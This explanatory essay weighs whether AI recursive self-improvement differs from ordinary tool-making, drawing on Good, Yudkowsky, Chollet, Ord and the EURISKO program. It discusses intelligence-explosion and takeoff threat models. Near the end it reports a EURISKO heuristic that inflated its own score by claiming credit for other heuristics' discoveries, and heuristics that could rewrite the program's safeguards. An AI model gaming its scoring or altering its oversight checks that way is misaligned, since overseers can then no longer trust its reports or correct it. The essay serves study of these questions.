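# Improving tools and improving the mind that makes them: is recursive self-improvement in AI a new kind of process?

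## What the dispute is about

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system is better at making further improvements. The phrase is used mostly about artificial intelligence, where the system is an AI that does some of the research and programming that produces better AI. Some researchers expect such a process to speed up until machines far exceed human abilities. Others expect it to resemble the history of technology so far, in which people have always used their best tools to make better ones without causing runaway growth in intelligence.

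The first view goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

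In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument step by step. A machine more intelligent than any person is better than any person at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the
second can be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers adds that the sequence continues only if each machine does what it is capable of, and that a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could break it. This growth in intelligence and a "speed explosion", in which faster computers shorten the time needed to design still faster ones, could each happen without the other, and Chalmers keeps the arguments for them separate.

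These steps yield a rising sequence, and a rising sequence can level off. Gains of a half, then a quarter, then an eighth never add up to more than one. To get an explosion, Good needs a further premise about the size of each step. (He also expected the machine by 2000. The date has passed, which counts against his forecast and leaves the argument where it was.)

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a now common view that AI systems will within a few years do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that this feedback will greatly speed up progress. This present-day form of the argument does not require a machine that surpasses people at everything. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence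 explosion. The survey was small, and those experts agreed only that an explosion was possible.

The software engineer Ramez Naam had answered this kind of expectation in 2010 with the example of the chipmaker Intel. Intel designs its microprocessors on computers that run on microprocessors. Faster chips allow more sophisticated simulations, and design software takes over more of the engineers' work, so Intel's output feeds straight back into Intel's ability to design. Yet its percentage growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes Naam at length and generalizes the point: the newest tools have always gone into the making of the next ones. Computers already do calculations in the design process that no person could do, and the result has been continued growth without an explosion. Even a million times as many software designers, Vinding argues,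 would soon run up against chip production and energy. Naam still takes the skeptical side, most recently in an essay of September 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

The reply is that the people who design microprocessors have the same kind of brain as the people who first planted wheat, whereas an AI could change the mind that does the designing. Vinding quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who write that a machine that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

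### Two carpenters

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this reply into a general account of design, and its terms are useful whichever side is right. In his *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an optimizer is whatever does the searching and designing, such as natural selection, a human brain, or an AI system. Its power is its ability to find the few good designs among a great many bad ones.

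Very few of the ways a carpenter could shape steel and wood would produce something that cuts a plank. When he wants a better saw, his mind is the optimizer that finds one of those few. The things he makes, such as saws, tables and houses, are the object level. The meta level is the structure of the optimizer itself, which determines how well it searches and designs. In the carpenter, it determines how many designs he can hold in mind, how well he guesses which tooth angle to try next, and how much he learns from a bad cut.

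Suppose someone makes a better saw. He uses it to cut more accurate frames and guides, then uses those to make an even better saw. This is a real feedback loop and may run for generations, but it operates entirely at the object level. He has a much better bench when he designs the tenth saw than when he designed the first, but he has the same mind. His mind is a protected level, a part of the optimizer that makes the improvements but isn't changed by them.

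Now suppose another carpenter can improve his own judgment about designing saws. Working at the same bench, he then finds designs he would have missed before, and also better ways to improve his judgment further. This is the kind of recursive self-improvement that people have in mind when they expect something new from AI. The definition covers successors, so it also includes a carpenter who could not change himself but could train an apprentice with better judgment than his own, who then trained a better one still.

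Real carpenters don't fit the first description perfectly, because practice and schooling change the brain. The dispute is partly about how deep that change goes.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving AI, write the general case as a formula. With *n* for the version number, it reads:

*X*ₙ₊₁ = *I*ₙ(*X*ₙ; Φₙ)

*X* is what is being improved, Φ is the feedback on how well it worked, and *I* is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. For the carpenter with the saw, *X* is the saw, Φ is the quality of the cut, and *I* is his mind, which stays the same for every version *n*. For the carpenter who redesigns himself, *X* includes *I*, so *I* changes with each version. Liu and colleagues stress that an AI system can keep getting better at its tasks without its improver getting better at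 improving.

None of this requires a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats Good's idea as one about feedback in technological development, in which AI agents, people, automated tests and computers may together form the system that improves. That reading is sensible, but if a whole research laboratory can count as the "self", then so can Intel, and so can civilization, and the skeptic may fairly say that recursive self-improvement has been going on for centuries. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responds to an AI researcher who regards civilization as already self-improving. He concedes that the world is full of such systems if the term covers every positive feedback loop.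 The dispute therefore depends more on which parts of the system change as it runs than on whether a loop exists.

### How an AI system is made and run

A current AI model is a large network of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out more or less random, and so does the network's output. Developers then gather training data, much of it text and images from across the internet, and run a training algorithm. The network makes a prediction about an example, and the algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the weights capture a great deal about language, code and the world.

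According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the Report's estimate that the largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. A further stage, post-training, adjusts the same weights with less compute, for instance by rewarding the model for mathematical answers or programs that a computer can check.

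After training, a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use, though some methods do update them. The same weights can still give better results if the model spends more computation on intermediate reasoning before it answers, or if developers give it a scaffold. A scaffold is the software that lets the model act, including prompts, tools, memory, search and the loops that call the model repeatedly. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that an agent can edit its own scaffold, which they consider the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

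In the carpenter analogy, the weights are roughly his brain, and the scaffold is his bench, notebook and saws. Data, training compute and the training algorithm are closer to what made him the carpenter he is: the examples he saw, the years he spent on them and the way he learns.

It matters which part of the system improves. A better scaffold can do a lot. For example, an agent stuck on an unreliable software test might get past it by writing a small debugging tool. But *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that fixed weights plausibly limit what any scaffold can achieve, so unbounded self-improvement would require changes to the weights or the architecture. The paper's mathematics assumes this limit, which is reasonable, but nobody has measured where it lies.

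An AI that improves the training algorithm, by contrast, does not change its own weights. As with the carpenter and the apprentice, the gain appears in the next model, which is trained with the better algorithm. One common measure of such gains is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The loop reaches the meta level if the new model is also better at finding improvements to training, but not if it is only better at answering questions about medicine.

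### Three separate questions

Much of the argument about recursive self-improvement runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The dispute is over whether improving the maker of tools differs in kind from making better tools. Naam and Vinding see one continuous process, in which the human brain is one component among many. Those who answer them see a break at the point where the designer itself becomes something to design. Such a difference could be real and still have modest consequences, for example if each improvement to the designer were harder to make than the last.

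Whether improving the mind differs in kind from improving its tools is a separate question from whether it makes growth faster. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claims about growth. Growth by a steady percentage need not be explosive. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with twenty years if it doubled every two years. Growth can also speed up without any change to the mind. Vinding accepts that growth in the world economy has sped up sharply in the past, and this happened without any redesign of the brain.

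Someone could answer yes to both and still doubt that the AI companies build today has the property at issue. An AI that writes much of a laboratory's code may just be a very good tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that more AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), on robots and similar systems, proposes three stricter checks: whether the system acts better, whether its new training procedure teaches better, and whether the improved improver goes on to improve itself. A robot could pass the first and fail the other two. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed outside standard, with people checking the results. Their survey covers published work, though, and the most advanced practice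 is inside companies that publish only part of what they do.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions. Experiments on people who think with writing and computers, along with theory, can help show whether a tool really differs from the mind that uses it. Growth models can show what would follow from a given rate of improvement, but the rate has to come from other sources. The historical record and economic measurements of past inventions show how far growth can accelerate while brains stay the same. Statistics on AI progress can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger computers. Experiments on self-modifying agents and observation of the companies that build AI bear on whether present-day AI already improves its own ability to improve.

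## The argument that rewriting a mind differs from making tools

The carpenter who redesigns his own judgment is hypothetical. In 2008, in essays and in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that everything that has designed anything on Earth so far has worked like the other carpenter, who improves his bench while his mind stays the same.

### The protected level

Natural selection came first. Genes mutate and recombine, and those that help their carriers reproduce become more common. This simple procedure has produced immensely complicated results, such as cats. Each adaptation opened the way to others, so complexity accumulated, but a cat's genes don't alter how natural selection works. In the essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compares natural selection to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It kept running in the background, almost unchanged, as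 species evolved.

Animal brains had little cumulative effect because what a cat learns, for example, is lost when it dies. Human brains could design a very wide range of things, and speech and writing passed skills from one generation to the next. Sciences and machines then accumulated far faster than biological adaptations had. Yet the brain itself also remained a protected level. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, did not give the discoverer a brain that follows it.

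Yudkowsky admits exceptions. Cells, DNA and sexual recombination changed how natural selection searches, and writing and science changed how people think. He thinks these support his case because each was a small change to the searcher and each began a new epoch. A system that could change everything about how it searches should therefore break with the past altogether. A skeptic can reply that if writing and science changed how people think even slightly, then improvements of the disputed kind have already happened, and growth sped up without becoming runaway growth.

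In 2008, some readers doubted that the brain is this fixed. One reader, Pearson, pointed out that people grow new cells in the hippocampus throughout life, and that blind people who read Braille expand the brain areas devoted to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he meant that the rules of learning are constant, while the brain's connections change all the time. Pearson replied that nobody knows whether those rules are constant. Another reader, Tim Tyler, argued that brains have shaped brains for millions of years through mate choice. Yudkowsky answered that mate choice added pressure to natural selection but gave it no foresight, because nobody ever chose a mate for a mutation that would become useful only many generations later.

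So the protected level is a fair description of the past if one allows for degrees. Nothing about AI follows from it yet.

### Five levels

To specify what stays fixed, Yudkowsky sorts the causes of any result into five levels, though he calls the boundaries partly arbitrary. In the table below, the middle column applies the levels to the carpenter, and the last column gives his view of how each level has developed.

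| Level | For the carpenter's saw | Development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built his brain | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive | The workings of his neural circuitry | Grew over hundreds of millions of years, then roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Knowing how to find things out, such as testing one change at a time | A few major discoveries, including science and professional specialization |
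| Knowledge | Knowing which steel holds an edge | Feeds on itself, perhaps exponentially |
| Object | The saw | Exponential, and over long periods somewhat faster |

For an AI, the metacognitive level is at first the work of human programmers.

Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the cognitive level because they can't observe their own neurons. They see knowledge and methods, and give those the credit. The difference that circuitry makes becomes visible when we compare a person with a chimpanzee. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet teaching a chimpanzee to test ideas by experiment achieves nothing. He drew the same lesson from early AI programs, which did almost nothing with the facts researchers wrote into them by hand.

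The chimpanzee comparison shows that science requires the right circuitry, but not how much a further improvement would help someone who already has human circuitry. Knowledge and cognition are also harder to separate in a present-day AI, because the same weights hold what the model knows and how it reasons. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the two could blur in an AI, though he thought they could often be told apart in practice.

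### An AI that rewrites its own memory

Suppose someone asks a very capable AI for a chess program. The AI applies its knowledge, methods and cognitive algorithms, and produces one. Now suppose the request is for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. The AI stores its own memories with X, so if it finds a better algorithm, it can install it in itself. An object-level task has then changed the AI's cognitive algorithms, which is the job of the metacognitive level, so in Yudkowsky's terms the two levels have become one.

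This step is a sound argument. It requires only a system that can install what it designs, not a forecast. A neuroscientist who works out a better way for the hippocampus to store memories can publish it but can't install it in her own brain.

The programmer Hal Finney questioned how much an AI would gain by rewriting its own memory algorithm. He asked what "better" would mean if the new algorithm stored memories well but retrieved them slowly, and added that he could rarely expect to improve much on a standard algorithm. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for, and could judge a change by how it affected the AI's other tasks. An AI without that understanding would need human programmers to help it keep improving. Even with it, self-improvement continues only if the new memory also helps the AI find the next improvement.

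### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky's mathematical picture starts with a bond. Say it costs $100 and pays 10 percent once a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $300 after thirty years. An owner who buys more bonds with it has gained about $1,645. In symbols, the total *y* in the first case depends only on the time *t*:

*y* = *m* · *t*

Here *m* is the yearly payment. With reinvestment, the speed at which *y* grows depends on *y* itself:

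d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*

In this equation *m* is the interest rate, and the solution that starts from *y* = 1 is the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky describes recursion more generally as the change from *y* = *f*(*t*) to d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*).

He then reads history as a chain of such equations, in which the output of each level drives the next. Under constant natural selection, brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. With roughly constant brains, technology grew exponentially or a little faster. Recursive self-improvement connects the last output to the first input, so that what the system produces at the object level sets the pace at the metacognitive level. Yudkowsky expects progress either to stall because improvements yield too few further improvements, or to accelerate explosively. It stalled for optimizing compilers and for EURISKO, a self-modifying program of the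 1980s. For anything in between, the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow path that his follow-up post *Hard Takeoff* calls the "soft takeoff keyhole".

By this point the argument is an analogy. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could solve such equations and get a description of a real AI, and he closed the earlier essay by calling its comparisons "mere analogic reasoning". He predicted that an AI would go from modest ability to far beyond everything else within weeks or hours, but this doesn't follow from the memory example.

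Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a way to check how narrow the keyhole is. A common version of the equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^*p*

where *A* is the AI's capability, *c* is a positive constant, and *p* sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If *p* is greater than 1, *A* heads for infinity at a finite date. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *p* lies between 0 and 1, growth never stops but its percentage rate keeps falling; at *p* = ½, for example, *A* grows with the square of time. Steady exponential growth does need an exact value, as Yudkowsky says. Growth that is neither flat nor explosive has the whole range from 0 to 1.

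Yudkowsky might call much of that range a flatline. In 2008 he used the word for an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. But a flatline in that sense includes much of what skeptics expect, so the two outcomes are closer than they sound.

Ord points out that the differential equations for explosive growth leave out the time an AI needs to design, train and test its successor. If this generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by a given date, however large the gains. That would require generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero like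 this. Growth can still be faster than exponential even if they don't, and Yudkowsky had said he did not mean a literal infinity.

A reader of *Hard Takeoff* asked how Yudkowsky could call the keyhole unlikely when he also held that no mathematics could predict the course of the process. He replied that one can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. That works for asteroids because astronomers know which orbits are possible, but nobody has a similar list of possible laws of AI improvement. Ord makes a related point about growth slightly faster than exponential, which looks vanishingly unlikely if one assumes the formula above and picks *p* at random. That result comes mostly from the choice of formula. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably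 won't set off an explosion, though he considers one credible.

### Diminishing returns within one field

Phil Goetz made the most specific objection to Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that knowledge speeds up its own growth only while it keeps spreading into new fields. Within one field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, returns are logarithmic, so each further step of the same size takes several times as much effort as the one before. An AI improving itself is working in one field, so its progress should slow in the same way.

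Goetz took the idea from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Owen Cotton-Barratt traces it to Rescher's *Scientific Progress* (1978) and thinks it is a law only in the way Moore's law is, as a good first approximation.

Yudkowsky asked Goetz what, other than diminishing returns, could plausibly slow an AI's self-improvement. Governments and bureaucracies hold back human growth, he said, but they exist because people are foolish and have conflicting incentives, and an AI could remove whatever was holding it back. He thought the historical evidence nearly ruled out diminishing returns. Natural selection acted on human ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and the later stages of their evolution did not take exponentially longer. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

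This answer is another analogy, and a fragile one. Natural selection tries small variations on an existing animal, while a researcher who understands a design can pick the best ideas first and may run out of them sooner. Yudkowsky himself mentioned this possibility as a small loophole. Goetz was not persuaded and said that anyone who thinks an explosion almost inevitable should work out the equations with specific numbers, which seems a fair demand.

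Goetz's law of logarithmic returns doesn't settle the matter either, because it allows for an explosion. Suppose an AI's capability rises by one point each time the total research effort grows tenfold. If every point doubles the speed at which the AI does research, each point takes about five times as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing. If every point makes research ten times as fast, the points arrive at a steady rate. If every point makes research a hundred times as fast, each takes a tenth as long as the last, and progress explodes.

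How fast progress appears to grow also depends on the unit used to measure it. Ord gives the example of Elo scores, the standard chess ratings, which are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. The progress of chess programs looks linear in Elo but exponential in the more basic measure.

*Why AI may not foom* argues from ordinary programming, where a program with 25 percent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. The biggest gains come early, from choosing the right general algorithm, and further work on the details brings less and less. This is true for a fixed task, but the limit matters soon only if present AI methods are already close to it, and nobody knows how close they are.

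Hanson compares minds to cities. Cities work well because people have got many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest. He thinks minds are similar, with parts that depend on each other so intricately that they improve best by degrees. This is a reason to doubt a single great leap, but a weaker reason to doubt that a machine could improve greatly through thousands of small improvements in quick succession.

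### Intelligence outside the skull

So far both sides have assumed that the brain does the designing and that tools assist it. François Chollet, the AI researcher whom Yudkowsky answered in 2017, rejects this assumption. In the passages of his essay that MIRI reproduces, he argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. A gifted person ten thousand years ago, he says, had a small vocabulary and no writing, and faced few problems that would have developed the gift. He adds that children who grow up without human company never acquire normal human abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He compares expecting great things from a better brain alone to expecting a factory to produce more because its conveyor belt runs faster.

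If Chollet is right, Yudkowsky finds a protected level only because he misidentifies the designer. The real designer is civilization, which changes its own workings all the time. It produces universities, scientific instruments and programming languages, and these become part of the system that designs what comes next. (Some philosophers go further and count a notebook as part of its owner's mind.) Chollet concludes that the loop has been running for a long time and that better brains "will not qualitatively affect it".

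The science fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar position in the *New Yorker* in 2021. Brain Networks Laboratory's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter* (2021) describes his central argument that people today are no more intelligent than their ancestors, but can use cognitive tools such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates to invent more powerful ones. Chiang holds that this is how recursive self-improvement happens, in civilization as a whole and never in an individual. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports his conclusion that an intelligence explosion seems less plausible the more one examines its implicit assumptions.

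A notation that only its inventor used would lead to little, but once thousands of people use it on different problems, a few of them will find its weaknesses and devise something better. This is a strong objection to the idea of a lone machine that improves itself, but a much weaker one to the idea of a large population of AI systems that share their results. Boaz (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but still accepts that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery.

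Vinding, who treats human ingenuity as one component of a large system of tools, puts the same thought in economic terms. Strong versions of the argument for an intelligence explosion assume that human software engineers are the main bottleneck, which Vinding doubts. If chips and energy would soon hold back even a much larger workforce, then asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the whole economy can.

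All three describe the past accurately. The claim that an AI would be one more component, and would affect the pace no more than earlier ones did, is a prediction. The history of tools supports it only if an AI resembles those tools in the way that matters for the pace.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky mainly tests Chollet's arguments by applying each of them to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body and surroundings, and it too is a small part of a larger system. Humans still became much more capable than chimpanzees, so the same facts about humans don't rule out something much more capable than us. This works well as a test of Chollet's general statements, but it leaves open whether the gap between humans and a more capable successor would be as large.

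The same reply deals with people of very high IQ. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. He also could not have had much mental machinery that others lack, because sexual reproduction breaks up rare combinations of genes. If an adaptation needs ten parts and half the population has each part, only about one person in a thousand will have them all. The differences between people therefore cover a very small part of the range of possible minds, and the careers of the cleverest people reveal little about the rest of that range.

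MIRI's page gives two examples from games to counter the claim that civilization is always the stronger designer. In the first, the chess champion Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human brains don't combine efficiently, since speech is a slow way to connect them. In the second, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from scratch and within three days surpassed everything that generations of human players had learned.

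The Go result is more impressive, and it refutes the idea that no single system can outdo a collective human effort. But Go has fixed rules and a computer can tell at once who has won, whereas AI research has to wait for experiments. AlphaGo Zero also kept the same learning algorithm for all three days, so its learning rules were a protected level, like the carpenter's. Yudkowsky agrees that the fast progress in Go didn't involve anything he would call a self-improving AI.

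They also disagree about the record of growth. Chollet holds that science has advanced at a roughly linear pace, and that self-improving systems in general do so because some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky points to world economic output, which has grown exponentially because people work their way around bottlenecks. The supply of wheat, for example, did not halt economic growth in the year 1200. He largely accepts Chollet's description of recent science but blames human institutions for the linear pace. Boaz thinks science has accelerated, because computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. If so, Chollet is wrong about the pace, but better tools explain the acceleration without anyone having rewritten a mind.

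Yudkowsky disagrees most sharply with Chollet's statement that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He expects their progress would be perhaps fifty times faster, with the rest of the gain lost to waiting for computers. He thinks giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. Both figures are guesses, but if Chollet is right, faster thinking should barely speed up progress.

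## Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

If thinking became faster, the resulting speedup in research would depend on how readily one improvement leads to the next. During his debate with Hanson in November 2008, Yudkowsky described three ways this can happen in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), and he added recursion as a fourth a day later. He wanted to explain why progress sometimes jumps.

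### Cascades

A cascade is a chain of developments in which each makes a different one possible. Farming kept people in one place and followed a yearly cycle, so trade became regular too. Traders began to record debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced the surpluses and cities that let some people spend their lives on a single subject. Yudkowsky thinks writing and specialization did more for the growth of knowledge than population growth did. Without writing, a hundred times as many people would probably not have built up a hundred times as much knowledge.

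In a cascade, one step leads to another that more of the first would not have produced. Growing more wheat, for example, doesn't produce writing. Each step needs its own explanation, so cascades are hard to predict, and plausible ones are easy to make up afterwards. Yudkowsky's other example is human evolution, where skill at guessing what others were thinking may have led to self-understanding, then language, then politics and a greater advantage for wit. He calls this a guess, and the fossil record can't confirm the order. If something like this happened, humans advanced beyond chimpanzees because each improvement happened to make another possible, and natural selection did not have to speed up.

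### Cycles and the Chicago reactor

A cycle repeats the same transformation, using the output of each round as the input to the next. You can recognize a cycle because a single description fits every round.

Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built from alternating layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, and others split more uranium atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another.

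Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On December 2, with layer 57 in place, his team began to pull out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered with neutron-absorbing cadmium. They moved it a little at a time, and after each pull the radiation rose and then leveled off. In the middle of the afternoon Fermi had it pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep rising, which it did. *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the reactor run, growing by a factor of about 16,000 over fourteen doublings.

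At a *k* of 0.9994, the trace would have leveled off again. Suppose a few stray neutrons keep entering the pile. Each leads on average to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on, so the total from each stray neutron is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.9994 this comes to about 1,667. The reaction settles at that multiple of the supply and stops if the supply stops. A process with *k* below 1 can therefore greatly amplify its input without sustaining itself. An AI that multiplied the output of human researchers a thousandfold could likewise be unable to sustain progress without them.

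The speed depends as much on Ord's generation time, the length of a round, as on the multiplier *k*. When *k* is 1.0006, one doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of splitting, so a round in Chicago lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If a round of AI improvement took six months, a doubling at the same *k* would take almost 580 years.

For improvements in general, the reinvestment multiplier *k* is the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers. The process dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky suggests setting aside the details of a self-improving AI and asking what its *k* is.

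### Insight

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Newton needed calculus for the motion of the planets, but it works just as well on problems that have nothing to do with gravity. We can recognize an insight by whether it helps with problems that nobody had in mind when they found it.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with imaginary creatures that evolve arithmetic piece by piece. They first evolve the ability to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers. Eventually their special cases cover almost everything they encounter, and general addition would no longer give them any advantage. The nearest thing to an insight in real evolution may be the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could make a far wider range of proteins than it did when it first evolved.

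One insight often leads to another, but insights don't quite cycle. Nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus that is twice as powerful, and then again to get one that is three times as powerful. Each advance takes a new insight, which is a problem for anyone who expects insights alone to produce steady acceleration.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Recursion, in Yudkowsky's sense, changes the thing that produces the improvements. We can recognize it by giving the changed system the same tools and problem as before and seeing whether it finds improvements that it would previously have missed.

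Very little happens in his first example. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on itself. The result is a faster compiler that applies the same optimizations as the old one. Running it on itself again produces the same compiler, because the first run made it faster but no better at optimizing programs.

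Yudkowsky then imagines a compiler with so many possible optimizations to search through that it always runs out of time and keeps whatever it has found by then. A faster version gets further in the same time, so this one does become better at improving itself. Say it starts at speed 1 and its first search finds a gain of 20 percent. The new version runs at 1.2 and does 20 percent more searching, so it finds a gain of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 over the original. The next search, at speed 1.24, brings the speed to 1.248, and the one after that to 1.2496. With *s* for speed and *n* for the round:

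*s*ₙ₊₁ = 1 + 0.2 · *s*ₙ

The speed stops changing when *s* = 1 + 0.2 · *s*, which gives *s* = 1.25. Each gain brings another gain one-fifth as large, so *k* is 0.2, and the reactor formula gives the same answer, 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

If the first search had found a gain of 50 percent, the limit would have been 2, and with a gain of 100 percent the speed would have risen to 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit. These figures assume that extra searching always yields speedups at the same rate, which Yudkowsky calls unrealistic. A real compiler would probably find the easy speedups first and stop improving sooner.

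So a system can improve its own ability to improve, feed every gain back in, and still end up only 25 percent better. People who argue that AI is different because it can modify its own mind need to show more than that it has this ability.

### EURISKO

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building Eurisko, a program that changed its own way of searching. His earlier program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM worked its way to arithmetic and prime numbers, but after about 200 discoveries it began to produce concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10. Lenat concluded that AM was still using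 rules about sets when it had moved on to numbers, so he wanted Eurisko to find new rules as it went.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how that program stores heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so heuristics can work on heuristics. One of them recommended generalizing anything that had often been useful, which included another heuristic, H12. EURISKO made a more general H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version seemed relevant far more often, but it never was. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. It made this last rule permanent after trying them all out and recording how they did. This is recursion by the test above, because it changed how the program searched afterwards.

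EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, and the program simulated battles and drew lessons from them. Most players brought about twenty large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and covered in small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. This was partly due to a general heuristic from the year before, that the best design is usually nearly extreme but not quite.

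Lenat admits that much of what EURISKO found were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

EURISKO also did well with microchips. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports new designs and design rules for three-dimensional circuits.

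But EURISKO relied on Lenat's help to keep improving. During the 1,300 hours of computer time spent on Traveller, he went through the results about every twelve hours, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and the program 40 percent.

Lenat also had to limit how much EURISKO could change itself. He had wanted it to be able to rewrite the code that controlled it, but whenever it did, it introduced bugs. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Lenat had designed the program to have no protected level, but its heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually put a small part of the code where they could not change it, to keep the scores accurate.

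### Why EURISKO stalled

Yudkowsky thinks EURISKO was in one important way more recursive than humans or natural selection, but that it stopped improving because too few of its improvements led to others. It made changes blindly or by simple rules. He says it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search, and that a better mind would have kept improving.

In 1983 Lenat, by contrast, still attributed most of the difficulty to how the program represented its heuristics. The heuristics had started out as long blocks of code, and almost any change to a long block breaks it. He and his colleagues split the blocks into small labeled parts, averaging three lines instead of sixty, and changes began to work much more often. EURISKO learned to suggest new kinds of parts itself, but people had made the change that most increased its ability to improve itself.

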